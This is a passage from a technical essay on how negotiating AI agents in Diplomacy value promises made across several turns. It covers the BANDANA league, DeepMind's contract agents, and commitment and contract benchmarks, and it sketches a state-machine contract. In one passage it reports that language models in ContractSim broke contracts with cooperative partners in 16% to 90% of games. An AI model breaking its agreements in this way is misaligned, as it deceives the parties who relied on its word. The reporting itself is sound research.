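England's agent makes the opposite mistake. It expects to gain Belgium as well as Norway with Germany's support, so its count rises from one to two. Promising to keep a fleet in Norway and then help Germany doesn't lower the count for 1901, even if the fleet could have been useful elsewhere. The promise limits England only in 1902, when the module has to obey it and plan around it. The deal therefore looks like a pure gain to the power helped first and like a favour with no return to the power helped last.

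Splitting the deal does not solve the problem. If the players leave England's return favour to a new negotiation in Fall 1902, England's agent will find that supporting Germany into Sweden adds nothing to its own count. Two agents that judge offers this way can trade favours within a turn but have no reason to trade them across turns.

Competitors could instead write their own estimate of what a promise was worth and use the module only to choose orders. Tan notes a warning in the manual that taking as many centres as possible in every phase might not be the best strategy. But the league gave competitors no formula for the value of a deal, and a good estimate for a promise due a year later requires some forecast of the board at that time.

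### How the league's agents judged offers

The organisers' example agent did not attempt such a forecast and accepted half of the proposals it received, at random. Tan reports that it made its own proposals by generating ten possibilities at random and choosing the one that would bring it the most centres if the others obeyed. Its code creates deals only for the current year and phase, but includes a comment that programmers may choose a later date.

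Agent Madoff has a more careful method. For each type of order, it calculates a probability of accepting. If another power asks it to support a move into an empty province, the formula is:

```
P = 0.3 × friendliness + 0.2 × (1 − strength) + 0.5 × (1 − need)
```

The first term depends on how the power asking for help has treated Madoff. Tan calls this score "hostility", but "friendliness" is a better name, because the score goes up by 5 when a power gives Madoff support and down by 10 when that power takes one of Madoff's provinces. The strength term makes Madoff more likely to help weak powers than strong ones. The last term depends on how much Madoff needs the unit for its own plans.

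Suppose Madoff plays Germany and England requests support into Belgium. England has neither helped nor attacked Germany, so its friendliness is 0.5. It owns three centres, so its strength is about 0.07. If D-Brane's module was only going to hold the army in Ruhr, the need is 0.5. The probability is then 0.15 + 0.19 + 0.25, or about 59%.

This calculation leaves out what England will do in return. Madoff would calculate the same 59% for the support order whether England offered Sweden in 1902 or offered nothing. The formula also doesn't include a date. It compares the request with the module's existing plan for the unit, and in Fall 1901 the module has no plan for what a fleet in Norway should do a year later.

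Madoff does favour powers that have helped it, but only weakly. Suppose it plays England and Germany's army gave the support into Belgium. Germany's friendliness could then rise from 0.5 to as much as 1. When Germany asks for help against the Russian fleet in Sweden, friendliness has a weight of 0.2 in Madoff's formula for occupied provinces. Germany's earlier support therefore raises the chance of help in return by at most ten percentage points. Germany would do far better to have England's order in a binding deal.

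An older bot, Diplominator, kept closer track of favours. Tan compares its method to a bank deciding whether to lend. Diplominator valued each move another bot requested by the worth of its destination province, and used those values as a currency. To judge whether a bot was creditworthy, it could count how often the bot had helped, or divide the number of times the bot had attacked by the number of chances it had to attack. Once a bot exceeded its credit limit, Diplominator stopped helping until that bot returned some of the help.

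A Germany that negotiated like this could support England into Belgium without any promise about 1902, and it would know roughly how much England owed. But it could not specify when England had to return the favour, or with which unit. Diplominator's accounts would have complemented BANDANA's deals well, because the accounts measure what a favour is worth over several turns and the deals specify the order that will return it.

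### The results

IIIA-CSIC lists Frigate, by Ryohei Kawata and Katsuhide Fujita, as the winner of the 2017 league, with Agent Madoff second, DDAgent third and NaiveThinkerG fourth. The 2018 competition had no winner. Kawata and Fujita won again in 2019, and a team of five received an honourable mention.

The ranking shows which agents did best against the field, but not whether negotiation helped them. The organisers compared the 2017 and 2018 entries with an agent that used D-Brane's module and did not negotiate, and none of the negotiators did significantly better.

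An agent can fail to benefit from negotiation because it proposes poor deals for the current turn, and the results do not separate those from deals with later dates, so they are not evidence against deals in installments. The language allowed competitors to promise an order years ahead, and the league's rules made such a promise unusually safe. But their shared module could not estimate its value, and the example agent they started from never proposed one.

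## DeepMind's contract agents: agreed limits on the next move

DeepMind's agents made deals only about the coming turn, but they could estimate how much a deal changed a power's chance of winning the game. BANDANA's agents, which could promise an order for a later year, had no good way to judge what the promise was worth. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, December 2022) defined these one-turn contracts for Diplomacy and tested agents that used them.

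### A contract as two sets of actions

In a position s, power i has a set of legal actions, A_i(s). An action here means a complete set of orders, one for each of the power's units. A contract between powers i and j is a pair of restrictions:

```
D = (R_i, R_j),   where R_i ⊆ A_i(s) and R_j ⊆ A_j(s)
```

R_i contains the actions that the contract still allows power i. If the power chooses any action outside R_i, it violates the contract.

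In Bachrach and Kramár's example, one player, Red, must not move from Ruhr to Burgundy and must move from Piedmont to Marseilles. The other player, Green, must move from Brest to Gascony. R_Red contains every action that meets both of Red's conditions, whatever Red's other units do.

Since R_i can be any subset, a restriction can express more about a single turn than a BANDANA deal can. For example, England could promise to send its North Sea fleet to either Belgium or Holland, and R_England would contain the actions that do either. But England's restriction cannot depend on what Germany orders in the same turn, because the contract lists the two countries' sets separately. The restriction also covers only orders, not their results.

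Kramár and colleagues say that, for simplicity, they consider only contracts about the upcoming turn. A contract therefore needs no dates, and the agents can check it as soon as the players reveal their orders.

### Two ways to agree

The agents negotiate under two sets of rules, called protocols. Under the Mutual Proposal protocol, each pair of powers has only one possible contract in a given position. Each agent decides whether to propose it, and it takes effect if both do. Otherwise, neither power is restricted.

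In the experiments, the contract offered under this protocol was Peace. A power violates it if one of its units tries to move into a province the other power occupies, tries to enter or hold a supply centre the other owns, or helps another unit do any of these. An agent at peace with several powers must choose an action that all of those contracts allow.

A Peace contract would suit the truce that England and Germany want in Spring 1902. Unlike in a BANDANA deal, the protected provinces depend on the current position, so the contract would cover an English fleet even at sea. But the players would have to agree on it in Spring 1902, and it would not require England to keep a fleet in Norway.

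In the second protocol, Propose-Choose, each agent may first propose one contract to each of the others. It then chooses one contract from all those it has sent or received, and two agents have a deal only if they choose the same one. To make matches more likely, an agent may say it would accept either its own proposal to a partner or that partner's proposal to it. If both partners accept both contracts but rank them differently, the program picks one at random.

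Under Propose-Choose, each contract specifies exactly one action for each side, so R_i = {a_i} and R_j = {a_j}. Each agent can have only one deal per turn, so the powers compete for partners. If England asks Germany for too much, Germany can choose a contract with France instead.

### Playing under a restriction

DeepMind built these negotiators from agents that already played Diplomacy without talking. Each agent has two neural networks, trained first on human games and then through trial and error, known as reinforcement learning. The policy network gives a probability for each action a power might take in a position, and the value network estimates each power's chance of winning from that position.

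To apply a contract, the agent sets the probability of every forbidden action to zero and scales up the rest so that they again add up to one:

```
π_i^R(s, a) = π_i(s, a) / (sum of π_i(s, a′) over all a′ in R_i),   if a is in R_i
π_i^R(s, a) = 0,                                                   otherwise
```

Suppose that in Fall 1901 Germany's policy sends the army in Ruhr to Holland with a probability of 50%, sends it to Belgium with 30%, and has it support England into Belgium with 20%. That 20% consists of 15% in which the fleet in Denmark holds and 5% in which it moves to Sweden. If Germany promises only the support, the probability of sending the army to Holland or Belgium drops to zero. The fleet then holds with a probability of 15/20, or 75%, and moves to Sweden with a probability of 25%.

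If a contract allows only one action, the agent takes it. Otherwise, it draws candidate actions from its restricted policy and simulates the next turn for each, assuming its partner will keep the contract too. It then chooses the candidate with the best estimated chance of winning.

### What a contract is worth

An agent uses Restriction Simulation Sampling (RSS) to decide whether to propose a Peace contract. It samples many possible sets of orders for all seven powers from their unrestricted policies, works out the resulting positions, and averages its own chance of winning across them. It then repeats the process with its own and its partner's policies restricted to orders the contract allows. If the second average is higher, it proposes the contract.

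The two averages may differ by chance as well as from the effect of the contract. To reduce this noise, the agent reuses the sampled actions that already respect the Peace and redraws only those that violate it. It also assumes that no other powers will reach agreements during that turn, which is often false but keeps the calculation manageable.

Propose-Choose needs a different method because the agents have to find a good contract among a vast number. By Kramár and colleagues' count, a turn allows between 10^21 and 10^64 legal actions. Their method, Mutually Beneficial Deal Sampling (MBDS), draws possible actions for the two powers from their policies. It keeps the most promising, judged by a weighted combination of both powers' chances of winning, and pairs each remaining action of one power with each of the other's. It then gives every pair a score:

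```
score = max(0, v_i − q_i) × max(0, v_j − q_j)
```

Here v_i is power i's chance of winning under the contract, and q_i is its chance without one. The score comes from the Nash bargaining solution, a game theory rule that picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains. A contract that leaves either side no better off scores zero.

Suppose England and Germany each have a 15% chance of winning without a deal in Fall 1901. With invented figures, three possible contracts might compare like this:

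| Orders for Fall 1901 | England's chance | Germany's chance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| England's fleet goes to Belgium with Germany's support | 20% | 14% | 0.05 × 0 = 0 |
| England's fleet goes to Holland, Germany's army to Belgium | 19% | 16% | 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004 |
| England's fleet goes to Belgium, Germany's army to Holland | 17% | 18% | 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.0006 |

The last two contracts each add a total of five percentage points, but the third scores higher because it divides the gain more evenly. Germany is also more likely to choose it.

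These scores assume that Germany has no deal if it turns England down. If France offers a contract that would give Germany a 17% chance, Germany should compare England's offers with 17% rather than 15%. The third contract's score then falls to 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, and the second's falls to zero. If France's contract would give Germany 18% or more, Germany would have no reason to sign any of England's three.

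MBDS estimates these alternatives by simulating the negotiations among all seven powers. In each round, it finds the highest-scoring contract for every pair and updates what each power could get elsewhere. It makes these updates gradually so that the simulated powers do not keep switching partners. The agent then proposes the highest-scoring contract to each partner. To choose among the proposed contracts, it finds the highest-scoring one with each partner, then picks the one that gives it the best chance of winning.

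### The results with binding contracts

Kramár and colleagues ran games with one to six negotiators and filled the remaining places with silent agents. All seven agents used the same policy network and the same basic method for choosing orders, so the two groups differed only in whether they could make contracts. The negotiators in these games always kept their contracts.

Across 10,000 games, negotiators using Propose-Choose won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents, and those using Mutual Proposal with Peace contracts won up to 1.56 times as often. The advantage grew with the number of negotiators, because each had more potential partners.

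The contracts differed as well as the protocols, so these figures do not show that Propose-Choose is the better protocol. An exact joint plan can include a supported attack, while Peace only rules out attacks. Kramár and colleagues note that another contract type might do better under Mutual Proposal. The negotiators using Propose-Choose also knew which players were silent and ignored them when picking a partner.

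Still, the agents gained considerably from contracts that lasted a single turn, while BANDANA's league entrants had failed to do so with any kind of negotiation. One likely reason is that DeepMind's agents judged a deal by its effect on the whole game, while D-Brane's module counted only the centres it would gain that round. The two experiments also used different non-negotiating opponents, so their results are not directly comparable. Both assumed that agents would keep their agreements. Kramár and colleagues later tested agents that break contracts and agents that punish those who do.

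### The first installment fits, but the repayment does not

England and Germany can write the Fall 1901 part of their deal as follows:

```
R_ENG = all English actions in which fleet NTH moves to BEL
        and fleet NWG moves to NWY
R_GER = all German actions in which army RUH supports fleet NTH to BEL
D     = (R_ENG, R_GER)
```

This matches the original terms and leaves the other units free. Under Propose-Choose, the contract would have to give every unit an order, including England's army, Germany's second army and the German fleet in Denmark. If the fleet were ordered to hold, Germany would be promising to stay out of Sweden that Fall, which England only expected it to do in the original deal.

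This contract cannot include the repayment. R_ENG may contain only actions that are legal for England in Fall 1901, when England has no fleet in Norway to order. A BANDANA order commitment avoids this problem because it can name a fleet that has not arrived yet.

The two players could sign a second contract in Fall 1902, in which England's fleet supports Germany's into Sweden. But England would be free to refuse, and might already have moved the fleet out of Norway. England's agent would compare England's chances with and without the new contract, and Germany's help the year before would matter only through its effect on the board. England might still agree because it wanted Russia out of Sweden, but not in return for that help.

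This also affects what Germany is willing to do in 1901. In the table above, supporting England lowers Germany's chance from 15% to 14%. Suppose England's promise of Sweden would raise it to 18%, and keeping that promise would lower England's chance from 20% to 19%. The full deal would score 0.04 × 0.03 = 0.0012, twice as much as the best one-turn contract. Germany's agent cannot find this deal because it uses the value network to evaluate the position after Fall 1901, and that position is the same whether or not England has promised anything.

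Kramár and colleagues say their methods can work with other types of contract. To value the running deal, an agent would have to simulate three turns of movement and the Winter builds between them, applying the right restrictions in each turn. That would take far more computing, and the agent would also have to store the terms until they fell due.

Some limitations the article acknowledges would make this harder. The networks were trained in games without negotiation and then stayed fixed, so the agents could not learn from experience that an outstanding promise is valuable. Each contract also binds only two powers, so England and Germany could not bring Russia into a three-way settlement over Sweden.

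### Learning agents that commit to several steps

DeepMind researchers had already tried binding agreements in simpler games. In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Anthony and colleagues, 2020), a contract took effect when two agents made identical offers, and the environment then blocked any action that would break it. When two agents that could sign contracts played against one that could not, the pair learned to eliminate the third and share a draw.

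In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) trained agents to propose and commit to actions while they were still learning to play, rather than adding negotiation to agents that already knew how. At each step, every agent announces an action, sees what the others have announced, and decides whether to commit. If they all commit, they must take the actions they announced. Otherwise, they all choose freely. Commitments in the basic version cover only the current step, as they do for DeepMind's Diplomacy agents.

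One of their experiments has the same structure as the deal between England and Germany. Two players repeatedly choose whether to give way. If exactly one gives way, that player loses 1 point and the other gains 2. If both or neither do, nobody gains anything. A commitment for a single step therefore cannot benefit both players. If they commit to taking turns over two steps, each loses 1 point and gains 2, for a net gain of 1 point.

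Zhu and colleagues let the agents commit to several steps at once, and the agents learned to alternate. The agent that gave way first could rely on the other to give way later because the environment enforced the whole plan. But the game is much simpler than Diplomacy, since the payoffs stay the same and no third player can stop an agent from doing its part. The agents never had to agree on what should happen if one of them became unable to do so.

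### Payments instead of promised moves

Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*, object to contracts that dictate actions. For example, in Cleanup, a game in which somebody must do cleaning work that mainly benefits others, no agent would sign a contract that only obliged it to clean. In the researchers' system, agents can instead agree to transfer reward to each other according to what they do, and any agent can veto the contract.

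Germany has the same objection to helping England in Fall 1901 for nothing. But Diplomacy has no money, and a player cannot hand over part of its chance of winning. So England can only offer its own orders in return, and it may not have one that helps Germany until the following year.

Language models can handle contracts with payments fairly well, at least in small games. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, which proposed contracts, voted on them and then played one of four games. One game was the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does. Players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing.

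Suppose the players agree that anyone who defects must give the other 2 points. Whatever the other does, a player then gets 2 points for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so cooperating is the better choice.

The models averaged about 7% without contracts and 80% with them, on a scale from 0% (everybody defects) to 100% (everybody cooperates). But Tewolde and colleagues used games that last one move, so there were no obligations to carry over to later moves.

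### Language-model contracts that last the whole game

Two benchmarks from 2026 have language models negotiate contracts that cover many turns. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, CT-Bench, in which two players cross a board of coloured squares. They spend a chip of the matching colour on each move, and neither starts with any chips of the other's colour. They can promise to spend chips on each other's later moves. Without a contract, they failed to keep 32% of these promises on average, with individual models ranging from 1% to 94%.

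Before play starts, the models can also negotiate a contract that lasts the whole game. In one version, a program stores the terms as a list of squares. For each square, it records which player must give up a chip, which player benefits, and the chip's colour. When the player who benefits tries to enter the square, the program transfers the chip automatically. In another version, a judge model rereads the whole negotiation each turn and decides whether the agreement covers the move.

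On boards where each player needed the other's chips, both players finished in 79% of games with the stored list, 61% without a contract, and 46% with the reread conversation. The models covered about the same number of squares under both kinds of contract, but they usually needed a few extra trades to finish, and models relying on the conversation proposed and accepted fewer of these. Wyse and colleagues tested six models released in 2025, each against a copy of itself, so newer models or mixed pairs might behave differently.

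The stored list carries promises from turn to turn but does not link them. One player must pay for a square whether or not the other has already paid for one, so the list resembles a BANDANA deal with events in place of dates. A player who has run out of the right chip when a payment falls due scores zero for the whole game, whatever the reason. Under such a rule, England would lose the game for failing to support Germany even if Russia had driven the English fleet out of Norway.

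*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) defines contracts in a way that can link installments. A DeepMind contract restricts the actions in one position, while a contract here restricts the players' joint policies, which cover how both will act throughout the game. A function C takes the complete course of play and returns 1 if it satisfies the contract and 0 otherwise. The players' policies comply if they satisfy the contract with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small allowance for failure.

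For England and Germany, C could return 0 whenever Germany gave its support in 1901 and England did not return it in 1902. This expresses the condition missing from both BANDANA and DeepMind's contracts. But C returns only one value for the whole game, so by itself it does not identify who broke the deal. The allowance ε allows for some bad luck but does not settle whether losing the fleet in Norway excuses England.

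Sajja and colleagues apply this definition in ContractSim, where a customer and a supplier negotiate a catering contract and carry it out over several weeks of payments and production. Prices change, food spoils and deliveries go missing. The models could write clauses for such events but usually did not unless the researchers prompted them to.

Players in ContractSim can break their contracts. The models broke contracts with cooperative partners in 16% to 90% of games. When the researchers told them not to defect or gave them institutional incentives to comply, the rate fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but the models also earned considerably less.

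## Linking the installments: a contract that remembers what has been done

England and Germany need a contract whose terms for Fall 1902 depend on what they did in Fall 1901. The contracts that Kramár and colleagues describe limit a power's orders in one position at a time, so they can't link the two seasons. One solution is to let the allowed orders depend on the history of play as well as the board, and to keep a record of what each power has done and still owes. Most of the parts come from research on contracts between programs, but the way they are combined for Diplomacy below is not a published system.

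### Restrictions that depend on the past

Let h be the history of the game, meaning every position and every order up to the current position s. The restriction on power i is now a function of h:

```
R_i(h) ⊆ A_i(s)
```

A_i(s) is still the set of legal actions. England's restriction for Fall 1902 could look like this:

```
If Germany ordered its support into Belgium in Fall 1901:
    R_ENG(h) = English actions in which fleet NWY supports fleet DEN to SWE
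               and no English unit moves to SWE
Otherwise:
    R_ENG(h) = A_ENG(s)
```

If a deal has only one installment, due this turn, R_i(h) is a single fixed set, as in DeepMind's one-turn contracts. In every other turn, R_i(h) equals A_i(s), so the contract doesn't restrict the power's actions.

*A Theory of Agreements and Protection* (Bartoletti, Cimoli and Zunino, 2013) uses a similar rule for contracts between online services. What the participants have already done determines what each may do next, and anyone who never performs an act that has fallen due is culpable. To apply this rule, the model needs only the set of acts performed so far, not the whole history.

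A Diplomacy program can also shorten the history, to a contract state m. After each turn it works out the new contract state from the old one, the position, the orders a and the resulting position s′:

```
m′ = δ(m, s, a, s′)
```

The restriction then depends only on s and m.

As in BANDANA, an order promised for a later turn may be impossible by the time it is due, which would leave R_i(h) empty. The contract needs a rule for that case, and the program must determine whether Russia forced England's fleet out of Norway or England moved it.

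### Debtors, creditors and conditions

Researchers call a promise from one program to another a social commitment. In *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, Singh (1999) writes it as C(x, y, G, p), where the debtor x owes it to the creditor y to make condition p true, and G is the group whose rules apply and which settles disputes. Later versions usually leave out the group and add a condition that must hold before the debtor owes anything.

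Chopra and Singh (2015), in *Cupid*, provide a short notation for such commitments. If Spring 1901 is turn 1, England's promise could read:

```
commitment Repayment ENG to GER
create     Deal
detach     SupportBelgium [2, 3]
discharge  SupportSweden [4, 5]
```

Each interval includes its first number but not its last, so Germany must give its support in turn 2 (Fall 1901) and England must return it in turn 4 (Fall 1902). Signing the deal creates the commitment. Germany's support "detaches" it, so England now owes its own support unconditionally. England discharges the commitment if it gives that support and violates the commitment otherwise. If Germany never gives its support, the commitment expires and England has not violated it.

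Unlike DAIDE's ORR clause, the commitment names the debtor. Cupid also computes the state of each commitment by searching a database of events, so a complete list of orders would be enough to reconstruct that state. Each event needs an identifier. Otherwise, if England owed Germany two supports into Sweden under two deals, a single order might settle both.

*Representing and monitoring social commitments using the event calculus* (Chesani, Mello and colleagues, 2012) describes a program that tracks commitments while the parties carry them out. The event calculus is a logic for working out what is true after a series of events. The program distinguishes between a promise to bring something about by a deadline and a promise to maintain something for a whole period. England breaks a truce the moment it attacks. But if England promises Germany support in either Fall 1902 or Fall 1903, it breaks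 nothing by withholding support in 1902, and Germany has no grounds for complaint unless England also withholds it in 1903.

Their rules assume that no two events happen at the same instant, whereas Diplomacy players reveal all their orders together. If a program processed Germany's orders before England's, it might name only Germany as the defector, even if both broke the deal that turn. The program should treat each turn's orders as a single event.

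### Independent promises, a chain, or a record

England and Germany could write their deal in three ways. They could join independent promises with AND, so that each power owes everything on its list whatever the other does. They could chain the installments, so that each falls due only if the powers performed the previous one. Or they could write a state machine, a list of possible contract states with rules for moving between them, which also records why an installment failed and who was responsible.

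A chain protects England if Germany withholds its support in Fall 1901, since England then owes nothing. But it also lets England escape repayment by breaking an earlier promise. The Spring 1902 installment requires England to keep its fleet in Norway. If England moves the fleet away, the powers have not performed that installment, so the Fall 1902 repayment never comes due.

The players could close this loophole by making each power's debts depend only on what the other power did, but they would still need a rule for when Russia intervenes. Suppose they add a clause that postpones the attack on Sweden if another power keeps either fleet out of position. England and Germany would then attack in the first Fall, up to 1903, in which an English unit can support Germany's fleet from Denmark.

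The state machine for the whole deal then works as follows.

| Contract state | What happens | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | In Fall 1901, both powers give the promised orders and England's fleet reaches Norway | Part performed |
| Part performed | In Spring 1902, both powers keep the truce and both fleets stay in place | Repayment due |
| Repayment due | In Fall 1902, England orders the support and Germany orders the move | Discharged |
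| Signed or Part performed | Both powers give the promised orders, but another power keeps a fleet out of position | Excused |
| Excused | England and Germany make the postponed attack | Discharged |
| Excused | Fall 1903 passes without a chance to attack | Lapsed |
| Any open state | One or both powers break a term that is due | Breached by England, by Germany, or by both |
| Part performed, Repayment due or Excused | Germany forgives the debt | Lapsed |

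Discharged, Breached and Lapsed are final. Leaving aside forgiveness, a program needs only two functions:

```
allowed(i, s, m):
    return the legal actions of power i in position s
           that meet every term due from i under m

update(m, s, actions, s_next):
    if m is final:
        return m
    broke = each power i whose action is not in allowed(i, s, m)
    if broke is not empty:
        return Breached by broke
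    if England and Germany made the attack on Sweden:
        return Discharged
    if this turn was Fall 1903:
        return Lapsed
    if m is Excused or a fleet is out of position in s_next:
        return Excused
    return the next state on the schedule
```

The position s_next includes any retreats and builds. In the Excused state, the truce still applies in Spring 1902, and the attack is due only in a Fall turn when both powers can legally order their parts of it.

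The contract starts as Signed and allows the same orders in Fall 1901 as the one-turn contract. If Germany orders its support, the state becomes Part performed even if France keeps England out of Belgium, because Germany gave the order it promised. If neither England nor Germany breaks the contract in Spring 1902, the state becomes Repayment due. England's support and Germany's move in Fall 1902 then discharge the deal, even if Russia holds Sweden.

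The three versions differ when something goes wrong.

| What happens | Promises joined by AND | Chain | State machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany withholds its support in Fall 1901 | England still owes its support | England owes nothing | Breached by Germany |
| England moves its fleet out of Norway in Spring 1902 | England still owes a support it cannot give | England owes nothing | Breached by England |
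| Germany moves its fleet to the Baltic Sea in Spring 1902 | England owes support to a fleet that has left | England owes nothing | Breached by Germany |
| Russia drives England's fleet to the Skagerrak in Spring 1902 | England owes support from Norway, where it has no fleet | Same as with AND | Excused; England owes support from the Skagerrak |

Even with the state machine, England can still cheat in the last case. England chooses where its fleet retreats, and if it picks the Norwegian Sea, which doesn't border Sweden, it cannot give the support that Fall. The program would still mark this as Excused. To prevent this, the players could add an installment for Summer 1902 that requires England to retreat to the Skagerrak if it can.

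This machine also ends the deal after any breach, however small. Players who want to overlook minor breaches would need a state that records the breach but keeps the remaining installments in force.

Other researchers have used similar states. *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* includes a Pending state, which suspends a commitment until somebody reactivates it. This resembles the postponed attack. In *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave teams of language-model agents commitment records with nine states. An agent may take only actions that fit the current state. For example, it cannot start work on a request that nobody has accepted.

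Their teams scored up to 18.7 points higher on task performance than teams using other ways of coordinating. This suggests that language models can work with such records, but the agents shared a goal and had little reason to cheat. The agent that assigned a task also decided whether the other agent had violated the commitment. In Diplomacy, that would mean Germany judges England. Since the orders are public, a neutral program can judge instead.

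### Why "I will if you will" can fail

Suppose England promises to support Germany into Sweden once Germany has supported England into Belgium, and Germany promises to support England into Belgium once England has supported Germany into Sweden. Both can wait forever without breaking either promise.

*Contract agreements via logic* (Bartoletti, Cimoli and colleagues, 2013) compares four ways for two parties to exchange promises. They apply to the two supports as follows.

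| Germany's promise | England's promise | What follows if both keep their word |
|---|---|---|
| I will support you | I will support you after you support me | Germany acts, then England |
| I will support you after you support me | I will support you after you support me | Nobody acts |
| I will support you if you promise to support me | I will support you after you support me | Germany acts, then England |
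| I will support you if you promise to support me | I will support you if you promise to support me | Both act, in either order |

To express the difference between waiting for an act and relying on a promise, they use Propositional Contract Logic. This logic has the ordinary "if … then", written →, and a "contractual" version, written ↠. If g is Germany's support and e is England's, then:

```
(e → g) ∧ (g → e)   does not imply   g ∧ e
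(e ↠ g) ∧ (g ↠ e)   implies          g ∧ e
```

The ordinary version requires each act to come after the other, whereas the contractual version says a party may act first if the other's promise guarantees an act in return.

Players should be careful about which promises they accept as guarantees. O'Neill (2018), in *Two-Party Agreements as Circular Sets*, argues that a simple commitment to perform is not enough, and that each party should demand the same kind of conditional promise it is making. The two promises then refer to each other. O'Neill describes each promise as the set of promises from the other side that would activate it, and the parties have an agreement when each promise belongs to the other's set.

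The signatures on a joint contract can make its promises reciprocal. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents (2026)* treats a promise as a one-sided statement and a contract as a collection of linked promises that all the parties sign. For a same-turn swap, England and Germany can sign a contract under which each owes its support that turn. Neither support should be conditional on the other, because the players write their orders in secret and R_i(h) can depend only on orders they have already revealed.

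The running deal avoids the deadlock by using dates. Germany owes its support in Fall 1901 unconditionally, and England's repayment a year later depends on whether Germany gave that support. Each condition refers only to earlier events, so the promises cannot be circular.

But somebody still has to go first. *A Theory of Agreements and Protection* proves that this problem arises in every finite exchange where each side wants what the other has to give. If every promise uses only the ordinary "after you", no set of contracts can both lead to an agreement and protect everyone. At some point in any successful exchange, one party has done its part without yet receiving everything it wanted in return.

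The contractual version solves this in the model only because the model counts a party as protected if it either avoids a loss or can show that somebody else broke the contract. The model assumes that a judge may then award compensation, but in a game of Diplomacy, Germany could prove that England withheld its support and still have no way to get Sweden.

The same work shows that agreement and protection can coexist if two parties take turns forever. Neither completes its side of the exchange before the other does. If one stops, the other has given one unreturned favour, which doesn't count as a loss in the example. In Diplomacy, a power can lose a supply centre through a single unreturned favour, and the turns can't go on forever because the game eventually ends.

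### What an outstanding debt is worth

DeepMind's agents could not value England's promise, because their value network saw only the board. To judge the deal, an agent needs a function that also takes the contract state as an input:

```
V_i(s, m) = average of V_i(s′, m′)
V_i(s, m) = V_i(s)                  if m is final
```

The average covers the positions and contract states that might follow if each power draws its orders from its allowed actions. Once the deal is over, the agent can use its old value function, V_i(s), though this choice ignores any lasting effect on the players' reputations.

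In the earlier invented example, Germany's chance of winning falls from 15% to 14% if it supports England for nothing, but rises to 18% if England is sure to repay. The outstanding debt is therefore worth four percentage points to Germany. If England repays with probability p, and Germany is back at 14% when England doesn't, Germany's chance is:

```
14% + p × 4%
```

Germany gains as long as p is above 25%. Repaying would lower England's own chance, so England's agent should count the debt as a disadvantage from the moment it signs.

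The value of Germany's claim on England can change with the contract state even when no unit moves. If Russia forces a postponement, the claim is probably worth less, because England may never get a chance to do its part. If Germany releases England from its obligation, the claim is worth nothing.

Nguyen and colleagues likewise include both the network of commitments and progress on the task in their description of the state. No agent in their system sees the whole network, and Diplomacy players also have incomplete information. France can see every order, but if England and Germany negotiated in private, France may not know that their deal requires England's fleet to stay in Norway.

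DeepMind's existing networks could not use m as an input without new training on games with debts. An agent could avoid retraining by simulating play until the contract reaches a final state and then using the old value function. If it considered ten outcomes at each of the running deal's three movement turns, it would have to evaluate 1,000 final positions, compared with ten for a one-turn contract.

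The number of possible contracts grows faster still. Suppose two powers each consider only ten actions per turn. They can form 100 one-turn contracts that specify an action for each power. Over three turns, they can form 100³, or one million, fixed plans. If the terms can also depend on one yes-or-no fact from each earlier turn, such as whether Germany gave its support, the contract has to cover one situation in the first turn, two in the second and four in the third. These seven situations allow 100⁷, or 100 trillion, contracts.

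*The Challenge of Negotiation in the Game of Diplomacy (2019)* notes that negotiation researchers had only recently begun to focus more on problems where a deal's value is difficult and slow to calculate. An agent could make the search manageable by using templates. For example, if it considered three supports that Germany might give now, five that England might give later and two possible dates, it would have only 30 contracts to compare. It would miss many good deals, but it would have time to simulate each of the 30 properly.

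### Promised results and open favours

Germany may want England to promise that Germany will own Sweden, rather than promise only a single support order. Singh defines commitments in terms of conditions to be achieved, so C(ENG, GER, Germany owns Sweden after Fall 1902) is a valid commitment. But it doesn't translate into a restriction, because no set of English orders guarantees that Germany will own Sweden.

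The program would have to check the result in the update function by looking up who owns Sweden in s_next. England could then order the support as planned and still be in breach. A restriction would remain useful for requiring or forbidding specific acts along the way, such as forbidding England to enter Sweden.

The players also need to decide what happens if Russia leaves Sweden and Germany takes it without help. Chesani and colleagues give the example of a car rental in which the customer owes the fee but anybody may pay it. In other contracts, the debtor must perform the act personally. If England promised that Germany would get Sweden, Germany should probably treat the promise as fulfilled. If England promised one support order, Germany might want to use it somewhere else.

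An open favour has no due date. Under Chesani and colleagues' rules, nobody can violate a promise without a deadline, because the debtor always has more time. The contract could instead let Germany call in the favour:

```
Favour open:  Before any Fall turn up to 1903, Germany may name one
              support that an English unit can legally give.
Favour due:   England must order that support this turn.
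```

If Germany never calls, the favour lapses after Fall 1903. R_ENG(h) contains every legal action until Germany calls, and only those with the named support afterwards. England may want exceptions so that Germany cannot demand help against one of England's allies or from the only unit defending London.

This kind of favour is harder to value than a fixed repayment, because Germany will call it in when it helps Germany most. An agent would have to simulate Germany's choice each Fall as well as England's response. Germany also has to tell England in advance which attack it is planning, so England could warn the defender.

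### Changing the deal and adding Russia

If England and Germany both decide in Winter 1901 to attack Russia somewhere else, BANDANA's Notary could reject their new deal because it conflicts with the old one. Nguyen and colleagues avoid this problem by numbering the versions of each commitment. A change takes effect only after both parties accept the new version, and a party that sends a message about an old version gets an error naming the current one.

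For England and Germany, the new version would also have to set the contract state. If Germany has already given its support, restarting from Signed would erase England's obligation to Germany. The players may want that, but they should have to choose it explicitly.

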